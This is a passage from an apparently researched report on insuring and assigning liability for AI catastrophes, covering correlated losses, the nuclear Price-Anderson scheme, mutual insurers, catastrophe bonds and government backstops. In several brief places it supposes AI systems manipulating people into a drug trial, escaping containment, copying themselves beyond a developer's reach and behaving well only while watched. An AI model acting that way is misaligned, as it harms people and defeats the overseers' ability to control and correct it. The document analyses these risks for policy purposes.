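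Other dangerous industries can buy more coverage. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, have limits in the low billions of dollars. Some companies hold several policies, which is how Trout arrives at a ceiling of $20 billion.

Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that after a catastrophe "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have enough capacity or expertise, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The National Law Review reports that the company also said it might be unable to get some AI cover at all. A prospectus is a poor guide to how likely a risk is, because lawyers list everything that could go wrong so that shareholders can't later claim they weren't warned. But the insurance industry's accounts suggest that this warning is realistic. American property and casualty insurers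 together had about $1.1 trillion of capital beyond their expected obligations in 2023. That capital has to cover unexpected losses on every house, car and factory they insure, and a $500 billion claim would use up almost half of it.

An unexpected loss can drive insurers away even when it is much smaller than what they pay for natural disasters in an average year. The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost insurers more than $40 billion. The industry as a whole could pay, but afterwards, as Rosanes notes, insurers restricted terrorism cover until governments agreed to share the risk. Verisk's *2026 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses Report* (2026) puts the average yearly insured loss from natural disasters worldwide at $171 billion, but that total comes from many storms, fires and earthquakes in different places, and insurers have charged premiums for all of them.

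A developer that can't buy enough cover can insure itself. OpenAI discussed setting up a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη πιέζει τους τεχνολογικούς κολοσσούς να «οχυρωθούν»*, a Greek account of the same Financial Times story. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for risks such as hacking. A captive sets aside money that managers would otherwise spend on chips, and it can buy reinsurance directly. But if OpenAI moved $5 billion into a captive, the group would be no richer, and a $20 billion claim would still leave it $15 billion to find elsewhere. A captive also wouldn't bring in an outsider with money at stake to judge whether OpenAI was being careful.

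### Why more customers don't help when losses come together

Even small losses can add up to more than an insurer can pay. An insurer normally becomes safer as it adds customers, because their good and bad luck cancels out. This effect, called pooling, works only if the losses are mostly unrelated.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the loss on one policy, a measure of how far it typically strays from its average. Let *n* be the number of policies, and let ρ be the correlation between any two of them, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always move together. The variance of the total loss has two parts: *n*σ² from the policies themselves and *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. Dividing by *n*² and taking the square root gives the standard deviation of the average loss per policy:

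σ√((1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*)

If the loss on each policy has standard deviation σ, the average loss across 10,000 unrelated policies has a standard deviation of 1 per cent of σ. If the losses on any two policies have a correlation ρ of 0.1, that figure rises to about 32 per cent. Adding customers barely reduces it, because it can't fall below σ√ρ. With a million policies it is still about 32 per cent.

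Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 of the earlier hardware shops, each with a 2 per cent chance of a $6,000 claim, an expected cost of $120 and a premium of $170. The standard deviation, σ, is $840 for one shop. If the claims are unrelated, the average cost per shop typically differs from $120 by only about $8, well within the $50 margin in the premium. If the claims have a correlation of 0.1 with one another, it typically differs by $266, more than five times that margin.

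A correlation as low as 0.1 could arise if the shops have a few unrelated accidents in 99 years out of 100, and in the other year the developer of the model they all use releases a faulty update.

| | Ordinary year | Year of the faulty update |
|---|---|---|
| Shops that claim | 155 | 4,600 |
| Claims | $930,000 | $27.6 million |
| Premiums | $1.7 million | $1.7 million |

The long-run average is still 2 per cent of shops a year. But to pay for one bad year, the insurer would need to save everything left after claims from about 34 ordinary years, even with no running costs. It has a 71 per cent chance of getting through its first 34 years without a bad one. Its record would then look excellent, and a competitor that charged enough to cover the faulty update would have lost its customers long ago.

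Reinsurance can usually absorb losses from natural disasters. A reinsurer can cover both hurricanes in Florida and earthquakes in Japan because one doesn't set off the other. But if shops in both places use the same AI model, a faulty update reaches them on the same day, and the reinsurer receives both sets of claims at once. CSIS therefore compares the failure of a shared model to terrorism or a pandemic.

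### How many losses a shared model could cause

More than 80 per cent of AI deployments depend on three model providers, according to GovAI. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re warns that a flaw in a widely used model could cause losses in many industries and countries at once (Bolivar, *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*).

Companies that use the same AI provider don't necessarily suffer losses together. If each shop's chatbot makes mistakes because that shop's own product sheets are muddled, the claims are nearly unrelated even though the model is the same. An outage, by contrast, affects every customer at once. The correlation between losses therefore depends on the kind of failure and on what each customer uses the model for. Insurers find it hard to see how customers use the model. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a report by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum from the risk-modelling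 firm CyberCube, explains that a scan from outside can establish that a company uses Claude but can't easily tell what it uses Claude for.

A model can become unavailable to all its users at once. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and withdrew it after three days under pressure from the US government. It returned on 1 July with new safeguards. Because no attack or technical failure caused the withdrawal, a business that lost income in the meantime might have struggled to claim on a policy that covers only those events.

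The closest precedent for a faulty update is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024. CrowdStrike, a security software company, sent an update with 21 input fields to computers that expected 20, and about 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. The company withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand, and airlines cancelled flights for days. Actuarial Review, a magazine for insurance mathematicians, cites an estimate by the insurance firm Parametrix that American losses exceeded $5 billion. Parametrix expected insurers to pay between a tenth and a fifth of the largest companies' losses. Cyber policies often cover lost income only after the first eight to 12 hours, and many companies had low coverage limits.

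The CrowdStrike failure was at least obvious to customers. If an AI model started approving slightly too many bad invoices, it would keep running, and its customers might not notice for weeks. But many of them could switch to another company's model in an afternoon, which is much easier than repairing thousands of disabled computers.

Estimates of the worst cases are scenarios, not forecasts. Insurance Journal (2019) reported a CyberCube scenario in which a long outage at a leading cloud provider cost $14.3 billion. The same study estimated a one-in-100-year insured cyber loss of $14.6 billion. Both figures predate today's AI models. Laux and colleagues sort possible AI failures into six families but don't estimate how much a catastrophe would cost.

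In AIUC's scenario, a severe AI event causes around $100 billion in direct losses, and the wider costs reach trillions if insurers then withdraw cover and businesses use less AI. AIUC sells AI insurance, so it benefits if people take such scenarios seriously. CyberCube counted insured losses, while AIUC counts all direct losses, so the gap between their figures doesn't show that the danger has grown sevenfold.

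If AIUC's figure is about right, the insurance industry could survive the event as long as policy limits spread the cost across many insurers. AIUC argues that the industry could offer AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if it coordinates. AIUC does not expect ordinary policies to cover the extreme cases, such as a collapse of critical infrastructure or the loss of control over an AI system.

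### Harm that nobody can trace

Liability fails in a different way when a company can pay damages but no victim can prove that it caused their harm. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot, and 10,000 of them would develop a certain mental illness each year without it. The chatbot raises that number to 11,000. Courts usually ask whether the defendant more probably than not caused the injury. For any one patient, the chance that the chatbot was responsible is 1 in 11, so all 11,000 would lose if they sued, even though the chatbot made 1,000 of them ill.

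If the chatbot raised the number of cases to 25,000, there would be a 60 per cent chance that it had caused any given patient's illness. All 25,000 patients could then win, and the company would pay for 10,000 illnesses that it didn't cause. Under the usual rule of proof, a developer therefore pays nothing for a widespread small increase in risk and too much for a large one. Applying the rule also requires knowing the normal rate of the illness, which a single patient can't work out.

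Harm is even harder to trace when it results from many systems interacting. On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Regulators took almost five months to publish an explanation, which centred on one firm's automated order to sell $4.1 billion of futures contracts and on trading programs that rapidly bought and sold those contracts among themselves. In 2015 prosecutors also blamed a trader in London. Economists still disagree about how much each of these contributed, even though exchanges record every trade.

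Companies often keep poor records of what their AI agents do. Rosanes expects that after an accident the business will blame the developer, and the developer will answer that the business set the agent up badly or gave it too much access, and both could be right. If five companies, each using a different developer's agent, had let their agents negotiate with one another before the accident, the victim might have ten firms to sue and no way to tell which of them could have prevented it.

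The third difficulty is that criminals cause some of the losses. In January and February 2026, an attacker used AI tools to break into more than 600 security devices in at least 55 countries. Laux and colleagues describe the attacker as unsophisticated, with AI making up for the lack of skill. The victims can't recover much from a criminal they can't find. To sue the developer, they would first have to establish which model the attacker used. The developer could then argue that it didn't commit the crime, and that the victims had protected their devices with weak passwords and no second login check. If the attacker ran a model with public weights on a private computer, there may be no record of its use.

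Premiums also won't make criminals more careful. As Trout writes, "Insurers will never replace the police." A developer can still be liable for carelessly making an attack easy, and a policy could cover that. But the insurer would have to estimate how many criminals will try, how skilled they will become and how often courts will hold the developer liable. Its experience with ordinary chatbot errors would not help with any of these estimates.

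### When there is nobody left to pay

Courts and insurers act only after harm has occurred, so they depend on society still functioning afterwards. Most computer failures are easy to undo. A company can restore its files from a backup, but it can't restore a burnt factory that way. According to Actuarial Review, the researcher Tom Johansmeyer argues that this puts a lower ceiling on cyber losses than on losses from other disasters. Actuarial Review suggests that AI may weaken this argument. A backup couldn't reverse the spread of a disease engineered with a model's advice, or of a model that had copied itself to computers its developer couldn't reach.

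Deaths are also hard to price. A court can order a company to pay a dead person's family, but in a large enough disaster the family may be dead too. People not yet born can't sue. The damages owed under liability theory for the worst outcomes would far exceed all the wealth in the world, so no company could pay them even if courts survived to impose them.

Bloomberg Law concludes that insurance may become largely irrelevant if AI does harm on a civilisational scale. The same is true of financial markets. Thezvi points out that if AI killed everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically. Investors who see a one-in-ten chance of this gain nothing by selling their shares beforehand, except perhaps the chance to spend the money sooner. Share prices and premiums therefore cannot be used to estimate how likely such a disaster is.

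An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would also kill the people who run AI companies, which gives them a strong reason to prevent it. But they weigh the risk to their own lives against their own gains, and they are a tiny fraction of the people at risk. Competition weakens this reason further, because a developer who expects someone else to build the dangerous system anyway may see little benefit in holding back.

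Insurers also usually learn from disasters, as nuclear insurers did from Three Mile Island, but after an irreversible catastrophe they would have no chance to correct their premiums.

Trout accepts that nobody can sell insurance against extinction, but argues that insurers could make extinction less likely by reducing smaller catastrophes with similar causes. An insurer that would have to pay if agents escaped a test and attacked a hospital has reason to demand better containment, which would also make it harder for a more capable system to escape for good. The argument is weaker for a danger that has no smaller version, such as a model that behaves well until it can take control permanently, because the insurer would have received no earlier claims.

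## Proposals to make liability and insurance work for catastrophic risk

In the 1950s, American power companies would not build nuclear plants without insurance, and insurers hesitated to sell it because they had no accident record to base prices on. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which required operators to buy insurance and capped their liability. Later amendments made operators share the cost of one another's accidents. Several proposals for AI copy parts of this scheme.

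### How the nuclear industry shares the cost of an accident

The act addresses disasters that an operator may be unable to pay for and that no single insurer wants to cover. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the sums as of July 2025.

| Layer | Who pays | The most it can pay |
|---|---|---|
| Private policy | A pool of insurance companies | $500 million per site |
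| Payments after an accident | All reactor operators, up to $158 million per reactor | $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same operators, up to $7.9 million per reactor | $750 million |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Congress decides whether to provide more | No set amount |

If an accident cost $10 billion, insurers would pay the first $500 million and operators would owe $100 million for each of the 95 reactors in the scheme. A company with ten reactors would owe $1 billion even if the accident happened at another company's plant, so it has a reason to care how other companies run their reactors. Congressional Research Service (2025) describes these operator payments as self-insurance by the industry.

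The act also makes it easier for victims to claim. After a severe release of radiation, operators must waive most of their legal defences, according to Congressional Research Service (2018). Ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so all claims go to one pool. The pool's largest test was Three Mile Island in 1979, when insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of what the private layer then provided. Operators have never had to pay into the second layer.

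The ceiling is the scheme's main weakness. Compensation for Japan's 2011 Fukushima accident has exceeded ¥10 trillion, several times what the American scheme could raise. Operators also have no financial reason to prevent damage above the ceiling. But a company's assets would limit payments even without a ceiling, and Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021), in *The Price-Anderson Act*, found that the American fund was larger than the next ten countries' private funds combined.

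### Who made nuclear plants safer

The pool that sells the first layer employs engineers who inspect plants, collect information for setting premiums and recommend changes. American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety* describes these inspections as supplementing those of the regulator, the NRC, and of INPO, an institute through which operators inspect one another. NEIL, a separate mutual insurer owned by the operators, covers damage to the plants themselves and has its own nuclear engineers.

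Trout reports that serious safety incidents at American plants have fallen more than tenfold and gives insurers much of the credit. Gudgel (2023), in *Insurance and the public–private management of risk*, also presents evidence that premiums and safety are related. But a badly run plant is likely to get a surcharge from its insurer and penalties from the regulator at the same time, so a correlation can't separate the insurer's effect from the regulator's.

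The timing suggests that insurers were not the main cause of the large improvement. They had covered nuclear plants for two decades when the core melted at Three Mile Island. The improvement came later, after the NRC had tightened its rules and operators had founded INPO.

The regulator also has much more power over a plant. A site with one reactor pays an average liability premium of about $1.1 million a year. If the reactor sells $1 million of electricity a day, closing it for a week costs the owner about as much as doubling that premium for six years. In 1987 the NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its own unheeded warnings to the company's board. Two top executives lost their jobs over the episode, which Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, cites as evidence of INPO's power.

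Insurance probably strengthened that peer pressure. NEIL requires its members to belong to INPO, and the NRC requires plants to carry the kind of property insurance that only NEIL currently sells. An operator that left INPO would risk losing the insurance it needs to keep running.

### A nuclear-style rule for AI developers

Trout's 2024 proposal would make developers strictly liable, up to a cap, for "critical AI occurrences", meaning events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Developers would have to carry insurance. Their liability would be exclusive, so victims could not sue the deployer or anyone else.

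Strict liability means a court does not have to decide what careful development of a frontier model looks like. Exclusive liability lets insurers commit all the money they are willing to risk to one company's policy, instead of dividing it among everyone a victim might sue. The cap on liability keeps premiums affordable. Trout argues that raising it far above about $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful.

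Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, objects that a cap on liability makes sense only if the purpose is to compensate victims, because a developer that expects to hit the cap has no reason to prevent a larger disaster. Trout replies that bankruptcy already caps what a company pays, and that a legal cap well above its assets, backed by compulsory insurance, would require more of it than current law does. That reply depends on the insurance being available, and Trout later estimated that insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company, a tenth of the suggested cap.

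Making only the developer liable also has a drawback. A hospital that carelessly gave an AI agent control of its drug pumps would owe nothing to patients harmed as a result. Trout thinks deployers can do less to prevent accidents as models become more autonomous, but the hospital could still have prevented this harm.

CSIS raises the more practical problem that a defect in an AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies that share no regulator. A reactor accident, by contrast, happens at one known site, and one agency supervises all the reactors. It may also be unclear when the scheme should start paying for AI losses. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought until January 2024 over whether the policies' exclusion for acts of war applied to a $1.4 billion claim.

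Trout would define the trigger in advance, for example by the amount of damage, the technical failure or the kind of infrastructure affected. That would work for an agent that shuts down a power grid, but less well for a million separate losses of $1,000 each, which add up to $1 billion, unless somebody can trace them all to the same model.

AI also has far fewer companies to share the cost. To raise $15 billion, five frontier developers would have to pay $3 billion each, and they might have much less money after an accident that frightened their investors and customers. CSIS still prefers this structure to other kinds of government support because the industry pays before taxpayers do. It cites a sketch from AIUC and its co-authors of a scheme with about $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions.

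### Compulsory insurance

A law requiring AI companies to carry liability insurance addresses two problems. Some companies could not pay for the harm they cause, and others underestimate that harm and so would not buy insurance voluntarily. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, has called for such a law, modeled on the rules for nuclear power.

The best evidence comes from a much smaller risk, that of oil and gas producers failing to plug their wells and clean up. In the early 2000s Texas began requiring producers to buy bonds that guaranteed money for this work. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that about 6 per cent of producers left the industry after the change, mainly small ones with poor environmental records. Among those that stayed, the smallest four-fifths cut oil production by about 4 per cent on average, while the largest carried on as before. Environmental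 problems, including those linked to contaminated groundwater, fell sharply.

This fits the theory of judgment-proof companies. But even the largest producers needed bonds of only $250,000, and the companies that sold the bonds understood oil wells. The study supports compulsory cover more strongly for a small business that runs AI agents than for a frontier developer.

Trout proposes a narrow law that would require only the few frontier developers to insure, and only against specified catastrophes, with at least $2 billion of cover each. The policy could not exclude attacks on critical infrastructure or harm from biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. A developer could not use a captive insurer, which is one it owns. Trout expects a broader law with limits of about $100 million to achieve little, because insurers would compete for customers, exclude the catastrophes and wait to learn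 about the other risks from claims.

Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6 to 10 per cent of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover. At 10 per cent, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, which the largest developers could afford. But a company with $230 billion in assets could pay a $2 billion claim without insurance, and an extra $2 billion would make little difference after a $500 billion disaster. Requiring $2 billion of cover would therefore do little about companies' inability to pay. Its value would come from the insurer, with $2 billion at stake, inspecting the developer and demanding changes. Trout's employer could profit from such a law, though Trout finished the research before taking the job.

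The law might also require coverage that no insurer will sell. Trout expects insurers to refuse if the required limit goes much above $500 million, which would leave developers unable to operate legally. The proposed solution is to pressure developers to set up an insurer of their own. If they do not, the government would make insurance companies cover them together through a joint underwriting association, probably at a higher price.

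### An insurer owned by the developers

Trout would rather see developers form a mutual insurer, which could address the competitive pressure to neglect safety. If five developers owned one in equal shares and it paid out $10 billion after an accident at one of them, the other four would lose $2 billion each. All five would therefore have a reason to want strict inspections of the most reckless member, and a safety rule that binds everyone would not put any of them at a competitive disadvantage.

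Mutuals have a better record on safety than other insurers, and Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is the obvious model. One of its features would suit AI. InsuranceNewsNet reports that NEIL can demand up to ten times a member's annual premium if it runs short of money, though it has never done so. InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited* adds that members must have a good credit rating or put up collateral, so that they could pay.

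Nuclear operators could cooperate more easily, however. When they founded INPO, most had no competitors in the areas where they sold electricity, so they lost no customers by sharing safety knowledge. AI developers would have to let inspectors examine unreleased models. Trout suggests that developers lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear operators have done, but OpenAI would probably not welcome an inspector on loan from Google. Permanent staff who are barred from working for a developer afterwards would be a safer choice.

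A mutual might also resist higher standards. Under negligence, courts tend to judge a company's care against what is normal in its industry. An insurer that covers the whole industry could limit claims by keeping the industry's standards low, because a better safety test at one developer would make the other four look careless. Trout therefore wants strict liability alongside the mutual, so that the insurer can reduce claims only by preventing harm.

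American antitrust law is probably not a serious obstacle to the mutual, because insurers have a partial exemption. The mutual still could not exclude a developer arbitrarily. Its lack of outside money is a harder problem. If a training method that all five developers use turned out to be dangerous, they might all need to claim at once, and the mutual would have only their own money to pay the claims.

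### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond raises that outside money from investors. They might put $1 billion into a special fund for three years, in return for normal interest plus $60 million a year from the developer or its insurer. If a specified disaster happens, the fund pays for the damage and investors lose some or all of their $1 billion. Otherwise they get it back. Because the money is already in the fund, victims don't have to rely on the investors being able to pay after a disaster.

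Investors held roughly $50 billion of catastrophe bonds in 2025, mostly covering storms and earthquakes. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has used them for earthquake risk. In late 2023, four insurers sold bonds covering cyberattacks, for a total of about $415 million. These sales are some evidence that investors will take on a digital risk with a short history, but not yet in amounts that would pay for a catastrophe.

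Investors like hurricane bonds partly because a hurricane rarely affects their other investments. An AI disaster probably would, since shares in AI companies make up a large part of many portfolios. Investors would want a higher return on a bond that loses money at the same time as their shares.

The trigger can also block or delay payment to the people it is meant to help. In 2017 the World Bank sold bonds to fund help in a pandemic. They paid nothing for a large Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, because too few people died in neighbouring countries. They paid about $196 million for COVID-19, but not until April 2020, when the disease had spread around the world. A simpler trigger, such as a named AI model causing a power cut of more than two days, would lead to faster payment but would exclude every disaster its designers had not imagined.

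Bondholders don't inspect anything, so they are a poor substitute for an insurer with engineers. But the return they demand could still be useful. If it suddenly rose from $60 million a year to $120 million, regulators would have a reason to ask what had changed.

### A government backstop

Governments can promise to pay when losses would overwhelm the insurance industry. After the September 11 attacks made terrorism cover scarce, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002. The act requires insurers to offer the cover, and the government shares large losses if the treasury secretary certifies an attack as terrorism. An insurer first pays claims equal to 20 per cent of its previous year's premiums. The government then pays 80 per cent of the rest, up to a national limit of $100 billion, and can recover some of this through a charge on policies.

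Suppose an AI law copied these terms, and an insurer with $1 billion in premiums faced $1 billion in claims. It would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $800 million, or $360 million in all. Now suppose a $500,000 safety measure would cut the yearly chance of such a loss from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. The measure would prevent $1 million of expected losses a year but save the insurer only $360,000, so the insurer would not require it.

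AIUC and its co-authors, who generally favour government involvement, warn that the terrorism scheme works as a subsidy and has made companies less careful, according to CSIS. This danger would be greater for AI because a developer that neglects safety creates the hazard, unlike an office owner who neglects security against terrorism.

A government could reduce the subsidy by charging for its promise to cover losses. Britain set up Pool Re in 1993 after bombings by the Provisional IRA, and insurers pay premiums into it before the taxpayer owes anything. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the US government guaranteed $500 million of losses above the private policy, but the operators' shared payments later replaced that guarantee. Trout suggests that a well-designed fee could work like a tax on the danger, though somebody would still have to estimate it.

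Supporters can also argue that taxpayers would probably pay after a national disaster anyway, so the government might as well set terms and collect a fee beforehand. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop but delay it until there are data on losses. It adds that the backstop will cost nothing if AI proves easy to insure, because it will never pay out. This is only partly true, because a free guarantee has value even in years without a payout. A $100 billion guarantee with a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of paying out in full is worth $100 million a year to whoever receives it.

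China has moved further in this direction. In March 2026, four government bodies issued guidelines for insuring priority technologies, including AI, with a national system of risk reserves and trials in three regions. Their stated purpose, however, is to speed up the use of new technology, and CSIS describes nothing in them that would make developers act more safely.

### Damages for a disaster that did not happen

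All these proposals leave out harm too large for anyone to pay for. Weil would make developers pay earlier, when a smaller accident reveals the risk of such harm. In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial cannot find enough willing patients, so it manipulates people into joining, and some suffer terrible side effects. The company would compensate them, and a court would also award punitive damages for the risk that a similar but more capable system could deceive people on a catastrophic scale.

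Suppose a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $5 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $500 million a year, but no court could collect $5 trillion after the disaster. Suppose also that smaller accidents with the same cause happen 1,000 times as often, or about once every ten years. If a court adds $5 billion to the damages for each smaller accident, the developer expects to pay an extra $500 million a year, which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe.

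| Smaller accidents for each catastrophe | Extra damages needed each time | Could a developer with $20 billion pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $5 billion | Yes |
| 100 | $50 billion | No |
| 10 | $500 billion | No |

Weil acknowledges that even punitive damages probably won't make developers careful enough if there are only ten warnings for every catastrophe, and that such damages have no effect on dangers that come without warning.

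A court would also have to estimate the risk. In a case over the break-in at Hugging Face, one expert might testify that such a break-in had a 1-in-1,000 chance of becoming a $100 billion attack on a power grid, which would justify $100 million in extra damages. Another might say 1 in 100,000, which would justify $1 million. For comparison, Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for community defences, a request OpenAI had not accepted when CSIS wrote. Even for nuclear reactors, whose parts engineers understood well, the official estimate and the insurers' estimate differed by a factor of 50. Weil wants safety researchers to develop better methods for estimating such risks. Awarding no extra damages also relies on an estimate, that the risk was zero, but a judge would still need a reason to prefer one expert's figure.

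American courts would probably not allow the award under current law. If the patients in the drug trial had suffered $2 million of harm, an extra $5 billion would be 2,500 times as much, far above the Supreme Court's usual ceiling of about ten times. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the Court upheld punitive damages 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim, a party to the lawsuit, far more. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit, and almost everyone at risk from an AI catastrophe would be outside it.

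A legislature could avoid some of these obstacles by creating a fine, payable to the state, for exposing the public to catastrophic risk. Either the fine or the extra damages would make small failures extremely expensive to admit. A developer facing $5 billion in extra damages could offer each injured patient many times what the injury was worth in return for a confidential settlement, and other developers would then never learn of the failure.

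### In addition to rules, or instead of them

By December 2026 no legislature appears to have made frontier developers insure against catastrophes or created an AI backstop like the one for terrorism. No one has announced a developers' mutual, an AI catastrophe bond or an award of the kind Weil proposes. Lawmakers have preferred reports and audits. Illinois and New York require frontier developers to obtain outside audits, and Connecticut will license up to five organisations to verify AI systems in a voluntary trial from July 2027. In Congress, a bipartisan draft from June would make the largest developers undergo an audit by a licensed auditor every six months.

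Weil argues for relying mainly on liability because nobody knows what rules would make a frontier model safe. A developer could follow every accepted practice and still release something dangerous, whereas a company that must pay for the harm has a reason to act on everything it knows, including any evidence that it should delay a release. Weil also blames the combination of capped liability and detailed regulation for stifling nuclear power.

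This argument is convincing for harms that a developer can pay for and a victim can trace, but weak for the disasters in this section, because owing $5 trillion does not deter a company that cannot pay it. A licensing requirement can stop a dangerous release whatever the company's finances. Weil partly accepts this, and would consider requiring developers to get approval before release, as drug companies do, if warnings turn out to be rare. But approval works only if the regulator has a test that can detect the danger, and a dangerous model that behaves well only while someone is watching might pass.

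Trout hopes insurance will help regulators by showing which precautions work, as car insurers did with airbags, but does not claim it can replace regulation. Trout also takes seriously the worry that governments will rely on insurers and never develop their own expertise. Nuclear power is weak evidence that insurance can replace rules, because American plants have always needed a federal licence too.

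Some bills would give developers protection from lawsuits in return for passing tests. Under an Ohio bill that was still in committee in August 2026, courts would presume that a verified system's owner was not liable for the risks covered by the verification. A victim could overcome this only with clear and convincing evidence of deliberate misconduct, of misleading the verifier or of hiding a serious risk. Weil warns that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks did with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that states would license the verifiers and forbid their staff to own shares in the companies they check. (Its report had funding from Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea.)

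Those safeguards make corruption less likely, but they do not help if an honest verifier misses something. The victim would then have no claim, and the developer would have less reason to look for dangers the test did not cover. A state could avoid this by requiring the test but keeping the developer liable even after passing it.
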